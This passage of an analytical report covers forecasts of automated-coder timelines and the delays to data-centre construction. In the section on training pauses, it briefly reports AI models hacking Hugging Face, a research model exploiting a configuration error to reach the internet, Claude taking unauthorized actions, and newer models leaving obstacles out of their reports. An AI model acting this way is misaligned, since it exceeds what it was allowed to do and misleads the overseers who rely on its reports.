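Here S is software efficiency, so if S doubles, a developer needs only half the chips to train an equally capable model. β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as S increases. If β were zero, constant research effort would produce exponential growth in S. Research effort depends on coding labour, how well researchers choose their experiments, and the compute available to run them. When chips are late, training runs are smaller and software also improves more slowly. Extra experiment compute has diminishing returns, and in the model's default settings a tenfold increase counts as only about a 4.5-fold increase.

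The compute comes from a forecast for the leading developer and is divided in fixed proportions between training, experiments and automated coding. The forecast shows growth slowing in later years, as chip production, investment and energy approach their limits. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also predicts that growth will fall short of the AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate of 435 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, mainly because of a bottleneck in EUV lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips.

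In a discussion with readers, the AI Futures Project explained that this slowdown spreads out the later dates. Suppose the modellers are wrong by a factor of ten about how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. That error shifts the date by one year while effective compute grows tenfold a year, but by more than three years once it only doubles each year.

The original model estimates how much effective compute is needed using time horizon, a measure developed by the nonprofit METR (2026). An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a given success rate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Each run draws values for uncertain parameters, such as how quickly the time horizon is doubling and how long it must be for an Automated Coder. The program calculates how much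 effective compute past doublings required, extrapolates to the necessary horizon, and then simulates growth in compute and software until they reach that level.

This process does not include buildings or power lines. To estimate how a six-month transformer shortage would affect the Automated Coder, a user would first have to convert the shortage into a change in the compute forecast.

### How the forecasts have moved

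In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was early 2032. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. Both forecasters now thought time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, down from five and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he considered necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

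The AI Futures Project's current revision, from August 2026, has slightly earlier dates still. Brendan Halstead, who joined the two as a forecaster, ran the model and got a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and an almost 90% chance by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

The new version also simulates the leading developer's training run, since a better algorithm doesn't help until the developer has trained a model with it. But it still uses the December 2025 compute forecast, even though Halstead now expects more capital spending than he did then. The dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would make them later.

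The AI Futures team has also broken down an earlier change of about five years in its forecast, between its 2025 model and the December version. Slower growth in compute and staff accounted for about one year, and including experiment compute accounted for about another. A smaller speed-up from AI helping with AI research accounted for about two years, and other parameters, mostly related to time horizons, accounted for the rest. Compute matters in these forecasts, but assumptions about how AI improves have changed them more.

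### When each doubling gets easier

The most sensitive of those assumptions is whether each doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

*T × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)*

months, or simply *nT* if *r* is exactly 1. Suppose that today's time horizon is one hour and the first doubling takes four months. Getting to one working year (about 2,000 hours) then takes 11 doublings, and getting to 125 working years, roughly what Lifland originally required, takes 18.

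| Each doubling takes | One year needed | 125 years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (*r* = 0.9) | 27 months | 34 months |
| the same time (*r* = 1) | 44 months | 72 months |
| 10% more time (*r* = 1.1) | 74 months | 182 months |

How demanding the requirement is matters greatly when *r* = 1.1 but hardly at all when *r* = 0.9, because at 0.9 even infinitely many doublings take only 40 months.

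The 2025 model behind *AI 2027* gave roughly 40% probability to a curve of the first type, with each doubling 10% faster and an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. A pseudonymous computational physicist who examined the code pointed out that this curve reaches infinity after 45 months wherever it starts. Even an AI with a time horizon of one nanosecond in 2025 would become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The physicist also found that the simulation drew random values for many other parameters but kept the 10% fixed, so the width of its forecast left out one of the largest uncertainties. More runs couldn't have fixed that. Historical data doesn't show which curve is right. The physicist fitted two faster-than-exponential curves that both matched the record closely, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite time horizon and the other predicted one of a few months.

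Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication. He disagreed with it about method, but accepted several points, withdrew one of his arguments and added uncertainty to the rate. The December model made the rate an adjustable parameter. Its developers also found that the old model had in effect set β to zero, so research never got harder, and that a bug had exaggerated how much early AI systems speed up AI research.

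They kept their preference for *r* below 1 because they expect AI to eventually outperform humans on tasks of any length, so the time horizon must become infinite at some point. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, also a physicist, objected that a software engineer does only about ten years of actual coding in a career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. The authors replied that this was reasonable and that anyone who agrees can set the parameter to 1 and lower the requirement.

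In December, choosing a purely exponential trend moved Kokotajlo's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034, although assuming a four-month doubling time brought it back to 2030. METR warns that this one parameter can put the milestone anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on it. The starting point is uncertain too. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of three and a half doublings, or about 14 months of progress at the recent pace. METR's measurements show the long-run trend better than they show any one model's position.

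Partly for these reasons, the AI Futures Project added two other ways of estimating the requirement in August 2026. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which the project trusts most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 today and thinks an Automated Coder corresponds to about 20. He expects uplift minus one to double every five months, so growing from 1 to 19 would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date around May 2028.

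All three methods produced similar dates. The authors find this somewhat encouraging, but the same people chose the parameters for each method and acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their existing views. Uplift is also hard to measure. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 draws partly on a survey in which Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold speed-up, while his lower bound of 1.04 comes from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect. Starting from 1.04 instead of 2 would delay the Automated Coder by almost two years.

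## The case that logistics models do not transfer to AI development

Sceptics distrust both kinds of simulation because people change their plans when a project runs late. The methods come from places like parcel depots and chip factories, where four assumptions usually hold. Processes are stable, so last year's durations are a good guide to next year's. Many similar items pass through, so there is plenty to measure. The modeller knows every route an item can take. And the items don't react to delays, so a long queue doesn't cause a parcel to switch depots.

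AI development breaks all four to some degree.

### Few sites and changing conditions

Logistics models assume that delay distributions stay stable over time, and this is the first assumption to fail for AI development. The wait to rent GPUs grew from days to months between 2025 and the spring of 2026, while data center construction got faster. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), from SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring, puts the median build time five months below what older planning models assume. A distribution fitted to several years of data would average over conditions that no longer exist.

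Using only recent projects to solve this problem leaves the modeller with too small a sample. If durations vary as much as in the Federal Reserve data, with a standard deviation of 15 months, the average of ten projects has a standard error of 4.7 months, which is about as large as the change the modeller is trying to detect.

Sites also differ in ways that affect how long they take to build. In spring 2025, Meta began installing GPU clusters, each worth over $100 million, in climate-controlled fabric structures before the permanent buildings were ready. At the site that SynMax describes, crews cleared the land in late April and had the first structures up eight weeks later. The site came online faster than any other project in SynMax's 2025 data. Yet Meta's 11 projects took longer than the industry average overall, so a modeller couldn't account for the difference by giving Meta a shorter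 distribution of build times.

SynMax excludes the fabric structures from its median as outliers. This does little harm to a forecast of national capacity. But a new capability may arrive as soon as one developer has enough chips for a bigger training run, and that developer could well be the one using fabric structures. A modeller who excludes outliers may therefore leave out the site that determines when the capability arrives.

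### Builders who change the route

xAI's Colossus, the cluster built in 122 days, shows how the network itself can change. According to Epoch AI, xAI first tried to work with Oracle's cloud business to train its Grok 3 model, then decided to acquire its own chips because that would be faster. A simulation set up around the Oracle plan would have followed the wrong project, however good its estimates of Oracle's delays.

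Meta's fabric structures had a similar effect within a single site, because fit-out no longer had to wait for the permanent building. On-site gas turbines likewise remove the wait for a grid connection, as at OpenAI's campus in Abilene.

The effect on the forecast can be large. At the illustrative site from earlier, three inputs are each three months late on average. Suppose the developer waits until only one input is missing, then starts a two-month workaround and uses whichever is ready first, the workaround or the missing input.

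| What the developer does | Average delay to fit-out | Chance of more than 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for all three inputs | 5.5 months | 5.4% |
| Pays in advance to get the chips on time | 4.5 months | 3.6% |
| Starts a workaround for the last missing input | 4.0 months | 0.3% |

Reacting late works better here than spending effort early because the developer can direct the effort to the input that turned out to be the problem. The average falls by about a quarter, but the chance of a very long delay falls almost twentyfold. A model that leaves out these reactions would therefore be most wrong about the worst cases, which are often the reason for running a simulation.

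The table favours the sceptics' case, though, because it assumes a workaround is always available, and workarounds have queues too. *AI for AI*, the September 2026 paper on electricity for data centres, gives a lead time of five to seven years for new gas turbines. That figure is for grid power stations, and smaller units may arrive sooner, but a developer without a turbine on order can't count on copying Abilene. The 122 days at Colossus are also a poor guide to how long the job would take if ten companies tried it at once.

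A developer can also respond to a late site by reallocating its existing compute. Suppose a company triples its compute every year and plans to use 30% of it for one training run. If all its new capacity arrives six months late, it has only 58% of the compute it expected. It can still start the run on time by raising the run's share to 52%, which leaves research and customers with about 40% of the compute they would have had. A model with fixed shares, such as the AI Futures Model, would instead shrink the training run along with everything else.

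In an essay for Epoch AI, Edelman and Ho suggested that leading developers might keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years, even if their total compute grew more slowly, by giving training a larger share. With the total growing 2.2-fold a year, that share would have to more than double every year, so developers could do this only for a while. That could still hide a hardware delay for long enough to make a forecast of the next model wrong.

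### Pauses are decisions

In all these cases the company wanted to go faster and found a way. But in 2026 the two leading developers also held back work they had the hardware to do.

In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped some of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause for the latest models it intended to release and an open-ended hold on its largest planned run. The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

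Anthropic then temporarily halted some of its own reinforcement learning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It had earlier said that it wouldn't need to pause as long as it kept to its safety guardrails (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). A simulation based on that statement would not have predicted the pause.

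In September, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company again paused training of its most capable models. It had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research systems, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

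OpenAI also canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the update had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra.

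Anthropic's longer pauses came earlier, at pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge body of data. In its October stock-market filing, the company disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*, 2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of its latest model would move from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted this delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work falls short. The company has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to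 improve safety*, 2026).

### Why past releases are a poor guide to these choices

A waiting-time distribution gives the probability that the next event comes within a given number of days. A forecaster who fit one to the gaps between past model releases would run into several problems.

Lists of released models don't record decisions to withhold a model. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't appear in such a list, so a forecaster who uses one sees only a somewhat longer gap before GPT-6.2 and can't tell whether the company withheld a finished model or took longer to train the next one. These cases are very different for safety, because in the first the capability already exists inside the company.

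Data on the pauses themselves don't help much either. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 14 and 11 days. An exponential distribution fitted to them has a mean of 12.5 days and gives a 3.5% chance of a pause lasting six weeks or more. Anthropic then announced a pause of at least six weeks. Two observations are too few to test any method fairly, and postponing pretraining is different from interrupting reinforcement learning, but no better data were available.

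Companies also change their standards, or at least apply them in ways outsiders can't predict. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. But OpenAI reported in its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles they had run into, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI released them anyway and said it was investigating. The fault may have been milder than in GPT-6.1, or better safeguards may have made up for it. In any case, a forecaster who concluded in September that OpenAI wouldn't release a model with this kind of fault would have been wrong in November.

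Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released publicly that meets its "High" threshold for self-improvement, meaning that it can contribute to improving AI systems. Its release date depended on a judgement about safeguards as well as on hardware and training time.

The economist Robert Lucas argued more generally in 1976 that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so relationships measured under the old policy can't reliably predict what happens under a new one. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their safety practices during 2026, so the record from before then comes from a time when they worked under different rules.

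### Putting decisions inside the simulation

Modellers have a good reply to much of this criticism. A simulation can include decision rules as easily as durations, and it does not have to make every item wait in a queue.

Take the release decision. Suppose that each finished model has a probability *p* of failing its safety tests, and that the developer then needs a fixed time to prepare a replacement, which can fail too. The number of failures before a success averages *p*/(1 − *p*), so

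*mean extra delay = p/(1 − p) × time to prepare a replacement*

OpenAI took about two months to replace the shelved model. If each replacement takes that long, a 10% chance of failure adds about a week on average, and a 50% chance adds two months. A simulation can apply the rule in each run and record both when the first model was finished and when one was released.

Rules like this also show how decisions and late hardware combine. Training can start once the compute and the safeguards are both ready, so a pause is another input to wait for:

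*training start = later of (compute ready, safeguards ready)*

Suppose the developer must use the illustrative site and delays the start by six weeks for safety reasons. All three inputs arrive within those six weeks in only 6% of runs, so in the other 94% the pause adds no delay beyond that caused by late hardware. This ignores fit-out, which would make the pause matter even less. A developer that already has enough chips running would lose the full six weeks. A model should therefore include pauses, but it should not simply add them to the hardware delay.

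Modellers can represent changed standards with regimes, sets of parameters that apply until some event triggers a switch. An incident might move a company from a normal regime to a cautious one with more failed tests and longer pauses. The company would also have less compute to spare in the cautious regime. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than training it). If the company had to fit this monitoring within its existing hardware, the monitored work would shrink by about a sixth.

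The most ambitious option is agent-based simulation, in which each company follows its own rules and responds to the others. Amodei called six weeks a "substantial" delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a modeller might make companies less willing to pause when a rival is close. But the right rules are hard to choose. Anthropic paused even though Amodei described the race as close. Its shares rose almost 16% on the day of his announcement, according to ABC News, although its filing warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and a modeller might reasonably have assumed that a pause would lower the share price. Share prices move for many reasons, however, so the rise may not have been a response to the pause.

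### A simulation in which supply responds to prices

*AI for AI* shows how much can depend on such rules. Its simulation has a simple version and a responsive one, both using figures for Texas. In the simple version, power stations and data centres appear at random times but at fixed average rates, adding just under 6 gigawatts of supply and 6 gigawatts of data-centre demand a year. The wholesale electricity price starts at $30 per megawatt-hour and averages $33.43 in 2031 across the 1,000 runs, with a standard deviation of $5.87.

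In the responsive version, an investor chooses how intensively to build. At every moment the program calculates how much one more power station would add to the investor's future revenue. With the cost settings in the published runs, the rule comes down to

*building rate = value of one more power station − threshold for investing*

or zero if the result is negative. For solar and wind the threshold is zero, and for large nuclear plants it is the highest. Extra effort makes completion likelier at any moment but doesn't fix the date, so construction remains uncertain.

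In the simulation, high prices do not attract enough new supply to relieve the shortage, and prices reach about $46–49 by 2031. Each new power station lowers the price the investor earns on all the existing ones, so investment falls towards zero as capacity builds up, even while data centres keep arriving.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a single investor owns the entire available supply. A newcomer with no existing power stations wouldn't care about lowering the incumbents' revenue and would probably keep building for longer. The calculation also ignores all revenue after 2031, which makes late investments look worthless. Because the responsive version uses illustrative costs and gives every data centre the same size, its prices aren't directly comparable with those in the simple version. The paper gives a plausible reason for supply to lag behind demand, but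 the $46–49 range shouldn't be used directly in a forecast of when sites will get power.

The adaptations that sceptics emphasise are also still missing from the model. Its data centres use somewhat less electricity when it gets expensive, but new ones arrive at the same average rate whatever the price. Their developers never switch to on-site turbines, move to another state or cancel. The paper lists the choice of when to connect, construction pipelines and cancellations as possible extensions.

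### Repairs that need precedents

Modellers can fix the assumptions about construction with data that exist or could be collected. They can give recent projects more weight and let average durations drift over time. They can also add fabric structures and turbines as alternative routes, each with its own lead time and queue, and let developers move compute between uses. The estimates will be rough, but companies have built enough data centres and power stations to check them against.

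Some missing precedents hardly matter. Small modular reactors, a new type of nuclear plant, have no commercial construction record, so the simple version of *AI for AI* assumes one new reactor every four years. These reactors make up about 1% of the capacity projected to be added each year, so even a large error in this assumption would barely change the result.

Release decisions are much harder to repair in this way. OpenAI prepared two updates to GPT-6 Astra in the autumn of 2026, shelved one and released the other. If these were independent draws with the same chance of failure, a 95% confidence interval for that chance would run from about 1% to 99%. With two months per replacement, the formula for the mean extra delay then gives anything from less than a day to about 13 years. Nobody believes the upper end, but that is because of background judgement about OpenAI, to which these two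 decisions add almost nothing.

More releases will narrow the range only if the companies keep making decisions in roughly the same way. They may not, because each new model can pose new dangers and governments may start making some of the decisions. Amodei has called for laws that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety also improves. We can't estimate how long such a block would last from past release delays, just as we can't estimate how long a war over Taiwan would stop chip production from past shipping delays.

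In these cases, a modeller can state the condition instead of assigning it a probability. The simulation then gives one set of dates if no company pauses and another if, say, every leading developer stops training for six months. Readers who disagree about how likely a pause is can still use both sets of dates.

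## How late data centres have been, and why the counts disagree

Data centre construction is better documented than release decisions. More than a hundred American data centres were due to open in 2025 alone, and a simulation can base its delays on what happened to them. But the firms that track these sites published figures in 2026 that seem to conflict. One expected up to half of the year's new capacity to arrive late, another found that builders had become five months faster, and a third barely changed its forecast.

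### What three firms counted

Sightline Climate (2026), a market-intelligence firm, published the most widely quoted figure, predicting that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would not be ready by the end of the year. It tracks 777 data centres worldwide, all larger than 50 megawatts and announced since the start of 2024. Developers had promised at least 16 gigawatts for 2026 from about 140 of them. Only about 5 gigawatts was under construction early in the year. The other 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction, although a site of this size usually takes 12 to 18 months to build.

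These numbers are not quite consistent. If 50–70% of the 16 gigawatts opens on time, that is 8 to 11 gigawatts, of which 3 to 6 must come from sites with no visible construction by February. Those sites would have ten months to finish work that normally takes at least twelve. Either the forecast is too optimistic or the count of sites under construction is too low.

Sightline's figures for 2025 describe what happened, so they are more useful for fitting a model. Of 110 projects due that year, 26% ran late and developers quietly moved the target dates of another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). In Sightline's own announcement, the 26% is a share of capacity, not of projects. "Late" seems to mean finishing after the end of 2025, since Latitude Media (2026) describes timelines spilling over into 2026. That definition would count a one-month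 slip from December to January but miss a nine-month slip from February to November.

A modeller can't work out the length of a typical delay from the share of projects that miss their planned year without knowing when in the year they were due. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution. If every project was due on 1 October, a 26% chance of slipping past the end of the year implies an average delay of 2.2 months. If every project was due on 1 July, the same 26% implies 4.5 months.

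Sightline sells its research to utilities, energy companies and investors. In June, Zou and Taylor announced in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that they were renaming the firm Currence and launching a product that rates whether announced data centres are real. The firm therefore profits when customers doubt announcements, but that doesn't make its figures wrong.

Satellite images from the monitoring company SynMax suggested that about 40% of US data centre projects due in 2026 were at risk of slipping by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. One example was a 1.4-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of 2026. By early April, crews had cleared land for six of its ten buildings and visibly begun work on one. OpenAI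 and Oracle both said the site was on schedule.

The five-month fall in the median build time also comes from SynMax, which reviewed 138 US projects due in 2025, with a combined capacity of 9 gigawatts. It is compatible with the 40% figure because SynMax measured that one against promised dates and the fall against older builds. For example, if the typical build time falls from 20 months to 15 while the typical promise falls from 18 months to 11, projects are built faster than before but finish four months late instead of two.

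SynMax's median also covers only projects that broke ground and leaves out extreme delays. A distribution based on it would therefore lack the long tail that matters most for the P80. SynMax sells project-by-project forecasts based on the same data.

SemiAnalysis dismissed the claim that half of 2026 capacity would slip. In the six months to June, its forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for North American sites that large cloud companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that other developers build and lease out. It also wrote that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction. If so, Sightline had missed many sites, which would explain the gap in Sightline's figures.

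A steady forecast doesn't mean that builders finish on time, though. SemiAnalysis had already discounted the dates that developers promised, so a site could open a year late without changing the forecast. Delays at some sites may also have cancelled out good news at others. The forecast could also be steady but wrong. SemiAnalysis counts as a success its prediction that CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, would have 1.7 gigawatts of active power by the end of 2026, but in June the prediction could only be checked against CoreWeave's own guidance. The article also advertises the firm's paid data and mocks cheaper rivals.

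Modellers who simulate total compute would expect a national total to barely change while individual sites fall behind schedule. But SemiAnalysis got its total by reviewing every site, which is a reason to collect detailed data even if the final forecast is a single curve.

### Why the counts disagree

Much of the dispute is about which projects to count. Developers initially announced that nearly 600 US projects, totalling over 30 gigawatts, would open in 2026. By April, SynMax considered about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts likely to open that year. If exactly those 10 gigawatts open, a count based on the April list will show no delays, while one based on the initial announcements will show that two-thirds of the capacity did not open on time.

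SemiAnalysis argues that most of the missing capacity was never realistic. It cites Data City, a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Texas that was due to open its first 300 megawatts in 2026 but shows no physical progress in satellite images. SemiAnalysis treats a project as high-risk until the developer has secured at least two of land, a power source, and permits. This filter is sensible, but a modeller has to measure delays on the same kind of project the simulation starts from, whether announced projects or sites under construction. A simulation that starts from announcements also needs the cancellation rate for announced projects.

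Trackers disagree even about how much data centre capacity opened in 2025. Sightline counted nearly 6 gigawatts worldwide, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026), while SynMax puts additions in the United States alone at about 11 gigawatts. Sightline's list leaves out projects announced before 2024, which probably explains much of the difference.

Whether a tracker counts projects or gigawatts can matter just as much. Suppose nine 100-megawatt sites open on time and one 1.4-gigawatt site opens late. The late site is 10% of the projects but 61% of the capacity. The count also depends on how a tracker treats campuses that open in phases. SynMax thought that one building at Shackelford County might be ready by the end of 2026. If it is, a tracker that records first power would count the whole campus as on time, even with nine of its ten buildings unfinished.

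Some accounts also report delays as cancellations. ProLift's *Tech companies need more data centers*, an article by a crane and rigging company, presents Sightline's 16 gigawatts worldwide as American capacity and says up to half faces "severe operational delays or outright cancellation". Sightline had found only nine cancelled projects. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the February figures in July under the name Currence, so a reader could easily mistake them for a second study.

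Forecasts for later years mostly estimate how much planned capacity will be built at all, rather than how much will be late. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) expects 121 of the 300 gigawatts that US developers have announced for 2027–2030 to be built. Its figures imply about 66% of the capacity planned for 2027–28 but only 26% of that planned for 2029–30. It also expects slow construction to push nearly a third of the 2027–28 capacity that does get built past its planned year. In October, Bernstein's analysts considered about 35% of the US pipeline credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs* (2026). The Week's *Data centers* gives a Goldman Sachs estimate of 50%.

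A full count for 2026 has to wait until the year is over. The best partial figure comes from Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*, who reports that capacity in the property firm's primary markets had reached 10.9 gigawatts by the middle of the year, with only 1.4% vacant. Customers are clearly taking space as fast as it opens, but we would also need the planned dates to settle the argument about delays.

The trackers do agree that smaller and newer companies tend to have worse delays. Sightline's analyst Olivia Wang told Latitude Media that delays were most pronounced among these companies, and SemiAnalysis' small revisions for the cloud companies' own sites fit that pattern. One of SemiAnalysis' examples is Core Scientific, a newer operator in this market. It promised to start delivering capacity to CoreWeave by mid-2025 and reach 250 megawatts by the end of that year, but satellite images in late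 October showed several buildings without any chillers. Almost half of the US pipeline now belongs to first-time developers, according to a Bloomberg columnist quoted in The Week. A modeller should therefore give experienced and new developers separate delay distributions.

### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, a European AI cloud company, is the main tenant of a 300-megawatt campus in Vineland, New Jersey. The developer, DataOne, had never built a data centre in the United States. In March 2025 it set a target of building the first 50 megawatts in four months, using prefabricated parts. SemiAnalysis compared the public targets with satellite images.

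| Capacity | Target set in March 2025 | Reached, by SemiAnalysis' estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MW | July 2025 | about October 2025 | 3 months |
| 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | 4–5 months |
| 100 MW | end of 2025 | not by then: about 25 MW was running in mid-December | unfinished |

Late deliveries from suppliers delayed the 50-megawatt building by about two months. The shell went up very quickly, but installing the cooling and electrical equipment took much longer. In September an executive declared the building almost ready, when it had enough chillers for only half that capacity.

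The first 50 megawatts took 10 to 11 months. That is six or seven months longer than the four-month plan but four or five months past the September target, so the delay for this one phase can reasonably be measured in two ways. SemiAnalysis still considers the phase very fast by industry standards. It would count as a success in a record of build times but as a failure in a record of missed deadlines.

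The campus ran late again in 2026 for a different reason. DataOne was replacing temporary gas generators with fuel cells, and in August Nebius expected "no significant impact" on the timeline, according to Asianet Newsable's *BE Stock Jumps After NBIS Says Switch To Bloom ‘Significantly Enhanced’*. Three months later, Nebius said it would deliver only slightly more than half of Microsoft's capacity at the site by year-end and the rest in the second quarter of 2027. UA.News' *Nebius plans to spend $40 billion on AI infrastructure in 2027* (2026) reports that Nebius attributed the delay to DataOne shutting down the generators faster than expected. New Jersey regulators had fined the facility $1.1 million.

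Sceptics accuse modellers of leaving out workarounds like these generators. A simple model of workarounds would still miss that the developer had to give up the generators before their replacement was ready. Yet the delay hardly shows in Nebius's growth. Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reports that the company cut its 2026 revenue forecast by $200 million, to $3 billion, in the same quarter in which its revenue rose 571%.

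### Oracle in New Mexico

Project Jupiter is a much larger campus near Santa Teresa, New Mexico, which STACK Infrastructure is building for Oracle to serve OpenAI. Under the published schedule, it would be operating in the last quarter of 2026. It was supposed to generate its own electricity with gas turbines in two microgrids. The plan was to seek a permit for each microgrid to emit just under the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year at which stricter rules for major sources begin. State regulators calculated that one could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388.

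In April 2026 Oracle gave up on the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which emit far less. But fuel cells also run on gas, and the site's only planned pipeline, due in August, had no approved route. The state had refused to let it cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. SemiAnalysis then moved its estimate of first power from 2027 to 2029. *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (D'Ammassa, 2026) reports that the state land commissioner refused the pipeline a second time in July.

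Oracle has been more optimistic, telling investors in June to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. In September it sent the developer a force majeure notice, which would let it delay payments if events outside anyone's control held up the site. ABC Money's *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026) gives a target date of 2028 and a new pipeline date of February 2027. Oracle said the project "remains on our planned schedule". If the site gets power in mid-2029, it will be more than two and a half years behind the original schedule and about one year behind the 2028 target.

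By November, the buildings were up but had no power. The state and the developers asked to cancel a December hearing on the air permit. KRWG, in *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026), expected the hearing to slip into 2027, when a governor who has promised to pause large data centres takes office. According to Ashraf, in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay*, the company building the power plant also gave up its right to a decision by 23 November because regulators might otherwise have refused the permit. SemiAnalysis' date of 2029 is still a forecast, but Oracle's date of early 2027 now looks very unlikely.

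This is an example of the merge effect. Only a model with separate inputs for the building, the fuel cells, the pipeline and the permit could have shown that switching from turbines to fuel cells would leave the date largely unchanged. But someone fitting that model in 2025 would have been modelling turbines, and would have had no pipeline refusals to fit it to. The case supports site-level simulation for an important site if somebody keeps updating the model, but it also supports the sceptics' doubts about setting one up once and running it for years.

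### Build times from satellite images

Epoch AI measures how long sites take to build, so its data don't depend on what developers promised. Its researchers follow sites in satellite images, estimate their power capacity from the size of the cooling equipment, and check the results against permits and company statements. Its database grew from 13 large American sites in November 2025 to 86 sites worldwide by September 2026, which together hold an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

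The start of construction is easy to see, but the start of operation often isn't, so Epoch assumes by default that it comes 150 days after the roof is finished. If real fit-outs take anywhere from three to eight months, Epoch will record many of them as five, which makes these data unsuitable for estimating how much fit-out times vary. Epoch also warns that true cooling capacity could be half or twice its estimate, although its model was almost exactly right in the two cases where the researchers knew the true figure.

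Epoch's range of 1 to 3.6 years is the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt, by which point part of the site may have been running for months. The lower end comes from xAI's projection for its Colossus 2 site, which wasn't finished when Epoch published the range.

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, used Epoch's data to estimate the time to first operation for the 20 American sites that had a start date. Sites that relied mainly on their own generators averaged 13 months, compared with 25 for those that relied on the grid. OpenAI's Abilene campus, for example, had its first 147 megawatts after 13 months. The averages include planned dates for unfinished sites, so they partly reflect developers' optimism.

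The Carnegie team raised its estimates to 18 and 30 months because it thought queues were getting longer and Epoch might have picked unusually fast projects. The extra five months are a judgement based on interviews and industry reports. Averaging the two routes gives 24 months for the United States, compared with 22 for the United Arab Emirates, 34 for Britain and 42 for Germany. None of these figures includes the time spent finding a site or getting early permits. The team argues that governments should speed up approvals, and it has only moderate to low confidence in its estimates for countries other than the United States.

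The 12-month gap between on-site and grid power is the most useful result for a simulation, because it justifies a separate distribution for each. But the 18-month figure for on-site power applies only if the plan works. Project Jupiter also planned on-site power, but it had neither a permit nor a pipeline 18 months after it was announced in early 2025.

Epoch AI's forecasts offer a limited test of its method. It forecast that the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater campus would open in March 2026, but searches in November 2026 found no confirmed opening date, so that forecast could not be checked. In November 2025 Epoch also expected Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to pass one gigawatt in January 2026 and Colossus 2 to do so in February. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the largest site in Epoch's database stood at about one gigawatt in March. At least one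 of these two forecasts was therefore roughly right, although this check also relies on Epoch's own estimates.

### Fitting delays when many projects are unfinished

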